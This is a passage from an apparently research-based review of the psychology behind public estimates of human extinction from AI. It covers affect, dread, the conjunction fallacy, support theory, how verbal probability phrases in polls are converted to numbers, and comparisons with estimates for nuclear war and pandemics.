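Feeling is faster than analysis, so time pressure should make people rely on it more. Finucane and colleagues had 54 Australian students rate the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies on seven-point scales. About half the students had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the rest had no time limit. The correlation across students between an item's rated risk and its rated benefit averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation. For alcoholic drinks, the most extreme case, the figures were −0.71 and 0.07. The evidence was weaker when the researchers instead calculated a correlation across the items for each student. Those correlations averaged −0.45 and −0.33, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

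In the second experiment, 213 students in Oregon read short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each student read only about benefits or only about risks, which the texts described as high or low. On average, students who read about high benefits lowered their ratings of risk, even though the texts gave them no analytical reason to. A text about how nuclear power reduces dependence on imported oil, for example, contains nothing about accidents. Information about risk also changed ratings of benefits. After students read that nuclear power was safe, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and their rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

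Many individual students did not follow the pattern. The texts moved the targeted rating in the intended direction in only half of the 657 trials. In 45% of those successful trials, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts, and in 23% it moved the opposite way.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Descriptions of high benefits lowered judged risk by an average of 0.62 points out of ten, but descriptions of low benefits did not raise it. If the same holds for AI, news of medical discoveries could make it seem safer, but articles calling chatbots useless would not make it seem more dangerous. They stress that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feelings cause the link between judged risk and judged benefit. Participants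 may have reasoned from one rating to the other, or taken "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

These experiments are also limited as evidence about extinction estimates because "risky" is ambiguous, and a high rating may express how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. *Affect Risk and Decision Making* proposes that people use feelings as a cue for probability judgements too, but Finucane and colleagues collected only ratings. Because a feeling has no units, the number people give still depends heavily on the answer format.

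### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied perceived risk by asking people to rate many hazards on qualities such as how deadly or how new they are. According to *Mapping acceptance* (2024), Slovic found that two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, underlay these ratings, and he plotted each hazard on a map with those factors as the axes. Hazards high on dread seem uncontrollable, fatal and able to kill many people at once. Hazards high on unfamiliarity seem new and poorly understood. Dread matters more to lay people than unfamiliarity does. *Laypeople and Experts risk perception of Cloud Computing Services* (2015) summarises the research as showing that the higher a hazard scores on dread, the more people want governments to reduce and regulate it.

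*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) analyzes the largest collection of such ratings, which covers 1,004 hazards, including artificial intelligence. It reports that a single dread-like component accounts for most of the variation in the nine qualities measured and correlates at 0.82 with how risky people consider a hazard. Unlike in Slovic's work, unfamiliarity did not form a clean second factor, and some ratings of how new or unknown a hazard is correlated with dread.

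Research on AI in particular more often describes it in terms of perceived risk and benefit. Gabbiadini (2024) treats perceived social risk and perceived social value as two opposed dimensions of how people see AI, much as the affect heuristic would suggest. Judged likelihood seems to be separate from both. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that people's overall valuation of AI followed the risks and benefits they saw in it, but had no significant relation to how likely they thought the developments were. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), AI experts gave higher probabilities than the public but saw lower risks. If feelings of risk determined judgements of likelihood, the public should have given the higher probabilities, at least for harmful developments.

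Those studies concern AI in general, which includes translation software as well as machines that might kill everyone. Extinction from AI would presumably score very high on dread, because it is fatal and catastrophic by definition and an individual can do almost nothing to control it. But even people who consider it practically impossible should rate it high on these qualities if they understand the question. A high dread score is therefore weak evidence of how likely a person thinks extinction is.

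### Emotion and insensitivity to probability

Strong feelings can also make people less sensitive to a probability they already know. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked some people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a short, painful electric shock, and others how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median payment to avoid a 1% chance was $7 for the shock and $1 for the loss. For a 99% chance, it was $10 and $18. So when the chance was 99 times as high, the median payment was 18 times as high for the loss but less than one and a half times as high for the shock.

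One explanation is that people react to their mental image of the shock, which is much the same at 1% as at 99%. This agrees with *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001), which argues that theories of choice under risk had neglected the role of emotion. If so, the weighting function described earlier would be more distorted for emotional outcomes than for money. *A shocking experiment* (2007) casts some doubt on this. Its participants chose between lotteries involving real electric shocks, and the estimated weighting function was similar to those earlier studies had found for monetary losses.

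Even if the original result holds, it describes how people act on a known chance, as probability weighting does, so it does not explain why they state high probabilities. For AI, it predicts that someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may want nearly the same precautions as someone who puts it at 20%.

An experiment with 1,000 Americans gives some support to that prediction. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should become society's highest priority. Some participants first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. This comparison lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, and more participants gave estimates of the likelihood of extinction that reached their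 own threshold. Yet it hardly changed their willingness to prioritize preventing extinction over problems such as healthcare and homelessness. Emotion may explain this, but people may also have had settled priorities. Either way, it would be a mistake to infer someone's probability of extinction from the policies they support.

Insensitivity could affect stated probabilities only indirectly. If respondents answer the probability question by reporting how strongly the image of extinction affects them, people with very different beliefs about its likelihood could give similar numbers. The shock experiment cannot test this because its participants did not estimate probabilities.

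### Availability and the detail of a scenario

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Scenes of AI disasters from films and news stories may serve as examples. But few of the British adults surveyed in 2024 named AI unprompted, so for many respondents the wording of the question may determine which scenes come to mind.

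Detail can make an event seem more likely even though each added detail makes it less likely. Under the conjunction rule of probability, two events cannot be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman showed that people often break this rule, and they called the error the conjunction fallacy.

*Conjunction Fallacy* describes one of their experiments, conducted at a forecasting congress in July 1982 with 115 professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes. One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group judged the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen,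 so it cannot be more likely. But the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to believe.

Critics have replied that people may not understand "probability" or "and" in the mathematical sense. Tversky and Kahneman also offered participants a bet on rolls of a die, which paid $25 if their chosen sequence of colours appeared. Many chose a longer sequence over a shorter one it contained, although the shorter one was bound to appear whenever the longer one did. The objection is weaker here because participants only had to want the $25. Tversky and Kahneman found that the error became much less common when they described problems in terms of numbers of people or cases, but that remedy is hard to apply to extinction.

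The same error could arise in a survey about AI. Some respondents might give a higher probability to "An AI system will design a virus, a terrorist group will release it, and humanity will die out by 2100" than to "AI will cause human extinction by 2100" because they can picture each step, even though the virus scenario is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. A researcher who described this scenario and reported the answers as the public's estimate of extinction from AI would probably overstate that estimate.

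Support theory, which Tversky and Koehler proposed in 1994, offers a more general account. It assumes that people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves, and that each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. A description that names particular causes usually has more support than a general one, because it reminds people of possibilities they would have overlooked. For example, suppose "extinction from AI" has a support of 1 for someone, and "no extinction from AI" has a support of 19. The judged probability is 1/20, or 5%. If a list of three ways in which AI could kill everyone raises the first figure to 3, the answer becomes 3/22, or about 14%, though the list may contain no new evidence.

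Tversky and Koehler tested the theory by asking students for the probability that a random death in the United States had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. But when students judged heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, their average answers added up to 73%. Listing examples within a single question is a milder change, and Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that listing atypical ones can even lower the answer, perhaps because they seem far-fetched. Descriptions of exotic AI disasters might also lower a sceptical respondent's estimate.

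Two surveys by Coleman and colleagues allow a rough comparison. In March 2024 they asked 251 Americans how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next 100 years, without naming any causes, and the median answer was 5%. A survey a year earlier had named nuclear war, an asteroid impact, advanced artificial intelligence and an engineered pandemic as examples. The median among participants without special training was 12%, even though that question covered only the rest of the century. Support theory predicts higher estimates when causes are named, but the surveys took place in different years with different people, so the list may not explain the difference. Coleman and colleagues call for an experiment that compares general questions with questions about single causes.

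These effects are also too small to explain the gap between the public and forecasters. The analysts' estimates differed by a factor of about three and the students' by about 1.3, while the median among US adults in 2023 was about forty times the superforecasters'. Support theory can even predict the opposite gap. AI specialists can think of more ways for AI to cause a disaster than lay respondents can, so they should give a higher probability when asked the same short question. This could be one reason why the public gave the lowest estimate of a much milder AI disaster in 2026. Many films show machines turning on humanity but few show AI causing a power grid failure, so the milder disaster may be harder for lay respondents to imagine.

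### Experiments with stories about AI

Several recent experiments have tested how reading or hearing about dangers from AI affects people. For the largest, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom for three surveys. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none.

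Headlines about existential threats raised ratings of how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, such a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first survey and 0.25 in the third, or about 6 to 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third survey, they rose by 0.31 points, but this was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Participants were randomly assigned to the headlines, so the headlines must have caused the increase on the five-point scale. But the question combined what AI will do with what it could do, and the ratings cannot be converted into percentages. Participants in the third survey also rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms, but rated the potential impact of the two about the same. That would be surprising if they especially dreaded extinction, though a ten-point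 scale leaves little room to rate anything above a serious harm.

A smaller experiment used an eerie article that was not about extinction. In *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception*, 170 Americans read a brief article about either social media platforms where AI programs talk to one another or AI that serves human needs. Those who read the first article saw AI as more of an existential threat and were more anxious about it. Heavy users of AI tools accounted for most of the effect. Because the design was random, the difference can be attributed to the article, but the experiment doesn't show whether the cause was the unsettling image or the new information about what AI programs can do without supervision.

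One advantage of the Harvard book talk survey is that participants gave probabilities, although only in ranges. Using the midpoints, Kestin and Soares calculated that estimates rose by an average of 12 percentage points among people who had previously heard a little about the subject, 10 points among those with moderate familiarity and 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. Estimates fell by 4 points among the ten self-described experts. The survey had no control group and did not measure fear. The event also combined alarming scenarios with arguments and counterarguments, so a listener who moved from 30% to 50% might have been frightened or persuaded.

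Before the talk, attendees who had heard a great deal about extinction from AI did not give significantly higher estimates than those who had heard little. This counts against the idea that hearing such stories permanently raises people's estimates, although the sample was small and the attendees had chosen to come.

Teaching people to reason about risks may have a larger effect than frightening them. In the 2023 survey by Coleman and colleagues, some of the 568 participants, chosen at random, first completed 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. They practised estimating how likely an event was and how bad it would be, then multiplying the two. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction this century was 5%, compared with 12% among the other participants. Their mean estimate was 15.2%, compared with 24.1%.

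This fall would be expected if people normally give an outcome a higher probability because it horrifies them, since the training made them consider likelihood and harm separately. But the training also gave people more practice with probabilities in general, and it included an unlikely volcanic eruption, which may have acted as an anchor. The researchers did not measure fear, so they cannot say whether the participants with the lowest estimates had also become calmer.

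### Fear as a response to the risk

Fear and high estimates could be correlated without fear causing the estimates. Someone who has read the arguments and concluded that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone has good reason to be afraid. A survey that measured both at the same time would find a correlation whichever came first. Personality differences could also produce one. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an online study in which people who were less neurotic and less lonely had more favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. Anxious people may expect worse from AI, but the study cannot show that their anxiety is the cause.

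Fear does not reliably go with pessimism about bad events in general, either. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated well-known experiments on how particular emotions relate to optimism about the future in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*. Among 780 Americans, they confirmed the predicted links for optimism overall and for positive and ambiguous events, but not for negative events, a category that would include extinction.

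Worry also does not always respond much to information about a threat. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports a study in which the political scientists Menon and Zhang showed people forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, with dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made workers only slightly more worried about their jobs. If worry about extinction responds as weakly, a person's fear may be a poor guide to how likely they think extinction is, even when that belief came before the fear.

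Dread can also be a reasonable response to features of a risk that its probability leaves out. Societies have recovered from wars and epidemics, but nobody would be left to recover from extinction or to learn from the mistake. This irreversibility is a good reason to take more precautions at a given probability, but not to raise the probability itself. Novelty and lack of control, however, are relevant to likelihood as well. An engineer would hesitate to call the failure of an untested machine a one-in-a-million event, and a lay respondent uneasy about a new and poorly understood technology may hesitate to give a very low probability for the same reason.

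Fear does not seem common enough to explain the typical answer. Most US adults in the 2023 poll worried little about AI in daily life. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans in 2024 to rank eight social issues, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind law and order. In the same survey, 27% said extinction within 100 years would be neither good nor bad. Fear more plausibly explains some of the very high answers.

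## Turning "somewhat likely" into a number

Many polls about extinction from AI ask respondents to choose from a short list of phrases, such as "very likely" and "somewhat likely", rather than give a percentage. Respondents therefore don't have to use decimals or fill in a blank box. But to compare their answers with forecasters' probabilities, someone has to convert the phrases into numbers, and the result depends heavily on a conversion that the respondents never saw.

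### Two polls from April 2023

From 7 to 11 April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens how likely AI was to cause the end of the human race. The question set no time limit. 44% called this outcome at least somewhat likely, and 10% thought it impossible.

On 14 April, Rethink Priorities put a similar question to 2,444 US adults, but asked separately about the next 10 and the next 50 years. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) estimates that 9% of the population considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. The most popular answer was "not at all likely", at 66% for 10 years and 46% for 50. The remaining answer, "only slightly likely", accounted for about a quarter for 10 years and a third for 50.

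So within a week, one poll suggested that nearly half of Americans expected AI to end humanity, while another suggested that nearly half saw no real prospect of it for 50 years. Part of the difference probably comes from the time limit. Elsey and Moss point out that YouGov's respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future. YouGov also asked the same respondents about extinction from any cause, and the share who called it at least somewhat likely rose from 18% within a decade to 51% within a millennium. The answer options also differed, so some people who would have chosen "only slightly likely" in the Rethink Priorities poll may have settled for "somewhat likely" in YouGov's.

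### What a phrase means to different people

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Wallsten and his colleagues asked people to assign numbers to probability phrases, and their answers varied a good deal. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the middle half of the answers for "possible" (the interquartile range) spanned as much as 43 percentage points. If that range began at 10%, it would end at 53%.

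Each person's own understanding of a phrase is also vague. Researchers describe this vagueness with a membership function. As Wintle, Fraser and colleagues explain in *Verbal probabilities*, the function gives every probability a score from 0 (the phrase does not fit at all) to 1 (it fits completely). For one respondent, "likely" might score 0 at 40%, 0.5 at 60% and 1 at 75%. Converting the word to 70% replaces this respondent's scores, and everyone else's, with a single number.

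Such differences can matter even among people who work together. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought an invasion of Cuba had roughly a 30% chance of succeeding, but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance of success". The person who wrote that phrase later said they had expected readers to take it as "not too good". Kennedy allegedly took it to mean something better and approved the Bay of Pigs landing.

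Some organisations try to prevent such misunderstandings by publishing a table of what their phrases mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses "likely" for a probability above 66% and "very likely" for one above 90%. Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the authors intended. Some participants could click on a link to the table, but they did so only about one time in eight, and on average 27% of their interpretations agreed with it. Others saw the official range in brackets beside each phrase, but their average agreement was still only 40%. The IPCC's ranges overlap, since a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", which may have confused some readers.

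Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 924 people, using a US intelligence table whose ranges do not overlap. They divided the overlap between each participant's range and the official range by the total span of the two. For instance, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, they share 10 of 19 points, or 53%. Average overlap was 32% without the table and 66% with the ranges in brackets. The measure is a little harsh, because it counts a narrow answer inside the official range as partial disagreement. Still, these readers were trying to work out what an author meant, and some had the definition in front of them. Respondents in a poll on extinction have no official definition to follow, so a commentator who applies one afterwards can expect a poor match.

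### Severe and rare outcomes

The same phrase can also suggest different numbers for different events. Mellers and colleagues report that "a good chance" of being assaulted sounded greater to most people than "a good chance" of rain tomorrow. They cite some experiments in which an event's severity affected how people interpreted such phrases, and others in which its base rate (how often such events happen) did.

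For extinction, severity and rarity may have opposite effects on the numbers people attach to a phrase. A general-purpose table will give too low a figure for "somewhat likely" if people attach higher numbers when the outcome is terrible, and too high a figure if they attach lower numbers when the event is rare. Severity seems to have mattered more than rarity in the comparison of assault with rain, since assault is far less common. But assault is a familiar event with a known frequency, and the balance may be different for something that has never happened.

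### From "somewhat likely" to 55%

One commentator, comparing surveys of different groups, took "somewhat likely" in the YouGov poll to mean more than 55%. Since 70% of respondents had called extinction from nuclear weapons somewhat or very likely, the median estimate for it would then be at least 55%. The commentator put the median for AI slightly lower, at possibly 50%. Both figures are far above the 2% that graduates gave in the tournament's public survey, and the commentator saw the gap as further evidence that how people are asked can greatly change their answers.

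The 55% threshold has some basis, since "likely" starts there in the US intelligence table. But it starts at 60% in NATO's table and 66% in the IPCC's, and none of the three tables includes "somewhat likely". In ordinary speech "somewhat" usually weakens the word that follows, so "somewhat likely" could easily include probabilities below 50%.

Other answers in the same poll suggest that many people used "somewhat likely" to mean a probability of 55% or less. 70% called nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity and 62% said the same of an act of God, so at least 32% must have said it of both (70 + 62 − 100). Humanity can end only once, so these respondents could not consistently give each cause more than 55% unless they counted a nuclear war as an act of God. Either about a third of the sample held contradictory beliefs, or "somewhat likely" meant something weaker to them.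 The second explanation seems more charitable, and people can consistently think that both causes "could well happen".

The answers also don't establish the 50% estimate for AI. Only 44% of respondents chose one of the two "likely" answers, so the median respondent either chose a lower option or was unsure. The conversion only places that person's probability below 55%, which is as compatible with 1% as with 50%. Excluding unsure respondents would not produce a stable answer either. If they made up 12% of the sample, the 44% would become half of those remaining, and the median would be at the edge of "somewhat likely". A small change in the number of unsure respondents could then move the converted median from below 55% to above it.

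Another way to estimate the threshold is to compare the poll with one that asked for numbers. Rethink Priorities' June 2023 survey found a median of 15% for extinction from AI by 2100. If people held the same views in both polls, the 44% who gave the highest probabilities in June would correspond to the 44% who said "somewhat likely" or "very likely" in April. That group starts a little above the median, so "somewhat likely" would begin at 15% or slightly more. The true threshold may be higher, because YouGov's question had no deadline and people should give a larger probability for a longer period. The estimate also has all the problems of the percentages it is based on, but it comes from a survey on the same subject and needs no official table.

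By the same comparison, the 46% who answered "not at all likely" to Rethink Priorities' own verbal question about the next 50 years would correspond to nearly everyone who gave a number below 15% in June. The longer deadline or news coverage between the surveys may explain some of this mismatch. Even so, it suggests that a person can call extinction "not at all likely" and then give it a probability of 5% or 10%.

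### How the options limit the answers

Respondents can choose only from the answers a poll offers. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI, had YouGov ask 1,001 voters whether AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. According to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a regularly updated list of polls, 28% said this was extremely likely, 25% very likely, 33% somewhat likely and 7% not at all likely. Three of the four options were degrees of "likely", so a voter who put the chance at 3% had to either exaggerate it as "somewhat likely" or dismiss it as "not at all likely". Although 86% of voters called an AI catastrophe at least somewhat likely, the options gave them little room to express moderate doubt.

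Rethink Priorities offered more options in the middle, but still only one for everything very unlikely. People who put the chance at zero, one in a billion or one in a thousand all had to choose "Not at all likely". Someone who put it at one in a million within 10 years and one in a thousand within 50 would have given the same answer twice, despite the thousandfold increase. The typical superforecaster, at 0.38% by 2100, might also have chosen that option, as might some AI experts at 3%, along with people who consider the whole idea absurd. Such a scale would hide most of the disagreement measured in the tournament.

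Coarse categories can discard useful information even when people choose them well. Mellers and colleagues report that superforecasters' geopolitical predictions became significantly less accurate when researchers rounded them either to the nearest tenth or to one of four values. Lay respondents' estimates may contain less fine detail, but coarse categories can also hide differences as large as that between 1% and one in a million.

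Numerical options can steer answers as well. In March 2023 the polling company Public First asked roughly 2,050 Americans to estimate the risk that an advanced AI would cause human extinction within a hundred years, with six numerical options to choose from. AI Impacts reports a median of 1%, the third lowest option. Less than three months later, when Rethink Priorities gave people a blank box, the median was 15%. The samples and the news differed, but respondents who see two options below 1% learn that such answers are reasonable, as the graduates did from their list of rare events.

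### A 2026 poll converted twice

Public First asked 2,064 US adults to rate the danger in words in a survey for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September 2026, the week after Coxon's resignation post. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one. Russian state news agency Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) adds that 15% saw a small risk and 7% none. The remaining 15% gave no answer.

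No official table assigns a number to "moderate risk", so an analyst must choose one. One defensible approach is to space the options roughly equally from 0 to 100%, because respondents may see "moderate" in the middle of the list and read it as halfway. Another is to make each step below "significant" ten times smaller, because people talk about danger this way. Most patients would call a 10% chance of dying in an operation a significant risk, and many would call a 1 in 1,000 chance a small one. The table applies both conversions to the people who answered and sets "almost certain" at 97% in each.

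| Answer | Share of sample | Equal steps | Tenfold steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 97% | 97% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 75% | 10% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 50% | 1% |
| Small risk | 15% | 25% | 0.1% |
| No risk | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| **Implied mean** | | **57%** | **22%** |
| **Implied median** | | **50%** | **1%** |

For the same answers, switching from equal steps to tenfold steps lowers the implied mean by 35 percentage points and the implied median by a factor of 50. The mean would fall much further without the "almost certain" group, which contributes 19 of the 22 points in the last column. Among everyone else who answered, the mean is 47% with equal steps and about 3% with tenfold steps. The result therefore depends heavily on what the 17% who chose "almost certain" meant. Some may have been almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity, not that it will.

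The choice between "risk" and "likely" also affects the headline figure. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters, in a poll ending on 3 June, said AI was likely to cause human extinction. In the September poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Coxon's warning may have alarmed people between the two polls, but people can also see a moderate risk of something without thinking it likely. "Concerned" is broader still, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Elsey and Moss observe of an earlier question that people who say they are concerned may mean that the outcome is probable, that it would be terrible or that they feel anxious about it.

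Verbal answers are more useful for tracking opinion over time, because the same phrase can be compared across polls without converting it to a number. In October 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, and 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). This was 9 points more than in April 2023. Differences in wording and sampling may explain some of the increase, but it is reasonable evidence that more people thought the outcome likely, whatever probability they attach to that word.

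### "Not zero", then 15%

Lina Khan's optimistic answer on a podcast was first "not zero" and then 15%, which shows how far a speaker's words can be from their own number. People normally say "not zero" to concede a possibility without making much of it, although it literally fits any probability above zero. An analyst with only those words might have entered something under 1%, the range the IPCC calls "exceptionally unlikely".

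Yet the table that US intelligence analysts use labels 15% "very unlikely". If Khan had taken part in Rethink Priorities' two surveys, she might have ticked "only slightly likely" in April and typed 15 in June. Her April answer would have put her in the large majority who did not consider extinction even moderately likely, while her June answer would have counted among the public's high estimates.

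## Nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids compared with AI

If people give high probabilities of extinction from AI because of how they handle small probabilities in general, they should also give high probabilities for disasters unrelated to AI. If they are particularly afraid of AI, their estimates for other disasters should be closer to the forecasters'. People's estimates for other threats to humanity provide a rough test. Their estimates for ordinary causes of death provide a stricter one, because death records show how common each cause is.

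### Causes of death with known frequencies

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues studied how well people know the frequencies of 41 causes of death in the United States. In one experiment, 74 people who had answered an advertisement in a student newspaper estimated how many Americans die of each cause in a year. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told 40 people that car accidents kill 50,000 Americans a year, and told the other 34 that electrocution kills 1,000. The table shows the geometric mean of the estimates for seven of the causes. A few very high answers distort a geometric mean less than they distort an ordinary mean.

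| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimate (given car accidents) | Estimate (given electrocution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 0 | 88 | 37 |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

People generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Botulism killed about 1 American in 100 million each year, and the two groups' average estimates were too high by factors of about 190 and 44. Smallpox had killed nobody in the country since 1949, but people estimated that it killed dozens a year. They were estimating numbers of deaths, so the crowded lower end of a percentage scale cannot explain the overestimates. People estimated some rare causes, such as lightning, fairly accurately or even too low. The reference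 figure also affected the answers, since people who had seen the larger one gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes.

People may make these errors because they know little about the causes of death they are comparing. Trouble with large numbers doesn't seem to explain them. In another experiment, students judged how many times more common one cause of death was than another, and they tended to underestimate ratios above about 50 to 1. Other students didn't show this tendency when they compared the frequencies of English words, which people come across far more often than deaths. With occupations, it appeared only at ratios of around 1,000 to 1. If lack of knowledge is the cause, the problem should be worse for extinction, which nobody has experienced.

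Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, repeated the estimation task with 45 people in Germany and questioned whether the pattern is a bias. They argue that much of it could be regression to the mean, because random errors alone tend to make estimates look too high for the rarest causes and too low for the most common ones.

The same reasoning works in reverse. When Hertwig and colleagues started from the estimates and looked up the true frequencies, the causes people had judged rare turned out to be more common than people thought. The two patterns were not fully symmetrical, so regression may not explain everything. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that people may also avoid very high numbers, or sensibly move uncertain estimates towards a typical value.

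The reversal makes it hard to use these studies to correct estimates of extinction from AI. An analyst can compare people's estimates for botulism with its true frequency and see that they are too high, but for AI the analyst has only people's answers, and in the German data low answers were on average too low. So although the studies show that people tend to overestimate events known to be rare, they don't show that an event to which people give a 2% chance is less likely than that.

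Lichtenstein and colleagues also concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes of death, such as murder and tornadoes, partly because newspapers report them so often. In *The perception of dramatic risks* (2024), Pachur tested this on the original American data and on two later studies from Germany and Switzerland. Media coverage exaggerated dramatic causes in all three countries, but people's estimates did so only in the American study. The three datasets combined provided moderate evidence that people misjudge dramatic and undramatic causes to the same extent. Deaths among people's family, friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates much better than media coverage did.

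Pachur compared how people ranked the causes, so the analysis could miss a dramatic cause that received an inflated estimate but kept its rank. The result is still a reason to doubt that frightening news stories automatically raise people's estimates. It may not apply to extinction, because respondents can't draw on deaths among people they know and have little to go on except news, films and other people's arguments.

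### Nuclear war and AI in the same survey

The graduates in the tournament's public survey also estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would cause human extinction. The table compares their medians with the superforecasters'.

| Extinction by | AI: public | AI: superforecasters | Ratio | Nuclear: public | Nuclear: superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.001% | 0.0001% | 10 | 1% | 0.001% | 1,000 |
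| 2050 | 1% | 0.03% | 33 | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| 2100 | 2% | 0.38% | 5 | 2% | 0.074% | 27 |

The public's estimates were further above the superforecasters' for nuclear war than for AI at all three dates. For 2100, the graduates gave extinction from each cause a 2% chance, so the difference comes entirely from the superforecasters, who considered extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war.

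Comparing the public with experts gives a similar result. The nuclear experts' median estimate for 2100 was 0.55%, and the graduates in the public sample gave an estimate nearly four times as high. Their AI estimate was a third below the AI experts'. The ratio of the graduates' estimate to that of either the superforecasters or the experts was about five times higher for nuclear war than for AI. That would be odd if an unusual fear of AI were the main reason for their high numbers.

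Compression in log odds explains part of this. If the formula is fitted to turn the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI into the graduates' 2%, it turns the superforecasters' 0.074% for nuclear war into about 0.9%. It correctly predicts a larger ratio between the two groups' answers for nuclear war than for AI, but the graduates' actual answer for nuclear war was more than twice the predicted figure.

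Some graduates may have estimated the chance of a nuclear war rather than the chance that one would cause extinction. Such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave far more than 5,000 survivors, the tournament's threshold for extinction. Someone who thinks a war is fairly likely and assumes it would kill everyone will give a high answer even if they have no trouble with small probabilities. The nuclear figure may therefore be high for a reason specific to nuclear war, which would make it weaker evidence that people generally overestimate small probabilities.

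For 2030, the graduates' median was a thousand times higher for nuclear war than for AI, which also shows that they did not simply write 1% or 2% for every unlikely disaster. A higher figure for nuclear war makes sense, because thousands of nuclear weapons already existed in 2022, while an AI able to kill everyone did not. The size of the difference is less reliable. If just under half of the graduates answered 0 for AI and just under half answered 1% or more, a handful of answers in between could put the median at 0.001%.

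### Pandemics

The tournament's organisers worried that open discussion of deadly pathogens could spread dangerous ideas, so they asked about extinction from disease only in private surveys. Williams reports in a post about the biological questions that the superforecasters' median for 2100 was 0.012%, for natural and engineered pathogens together. The median among seven experts on biological risk was 1.01%, about 84 times as high. A lay respondent who answered 1% would be far above the superforecasters' median but very close to the experts' median.

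Historical rates can help estimate the chance of smaller epidemics, but not the chance of extinction, because no epidemic has come close to killing everyone. The forecasters' teams most often put the historical chance of a disease killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% per year. If that rate continued, the chance of such an epidemic by 2100 would be about 20 to 24%. Most forecasters gave a lower figure because they thought modern medicine had reduced the danger from natural diseases.

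Lay people and forecasters also seem to rank these dangers differently. Every group in the tournament considered pathogens less likely to cause extinction than AI or nuclear war. In the 2024 British survey by Elsey and Moss, about four times as many people named pandemics as named AI. Most of them had lived through COVID-19 only a few years earlier, which probably helped pandemics come to mind.

### Asteroids and other natural causes

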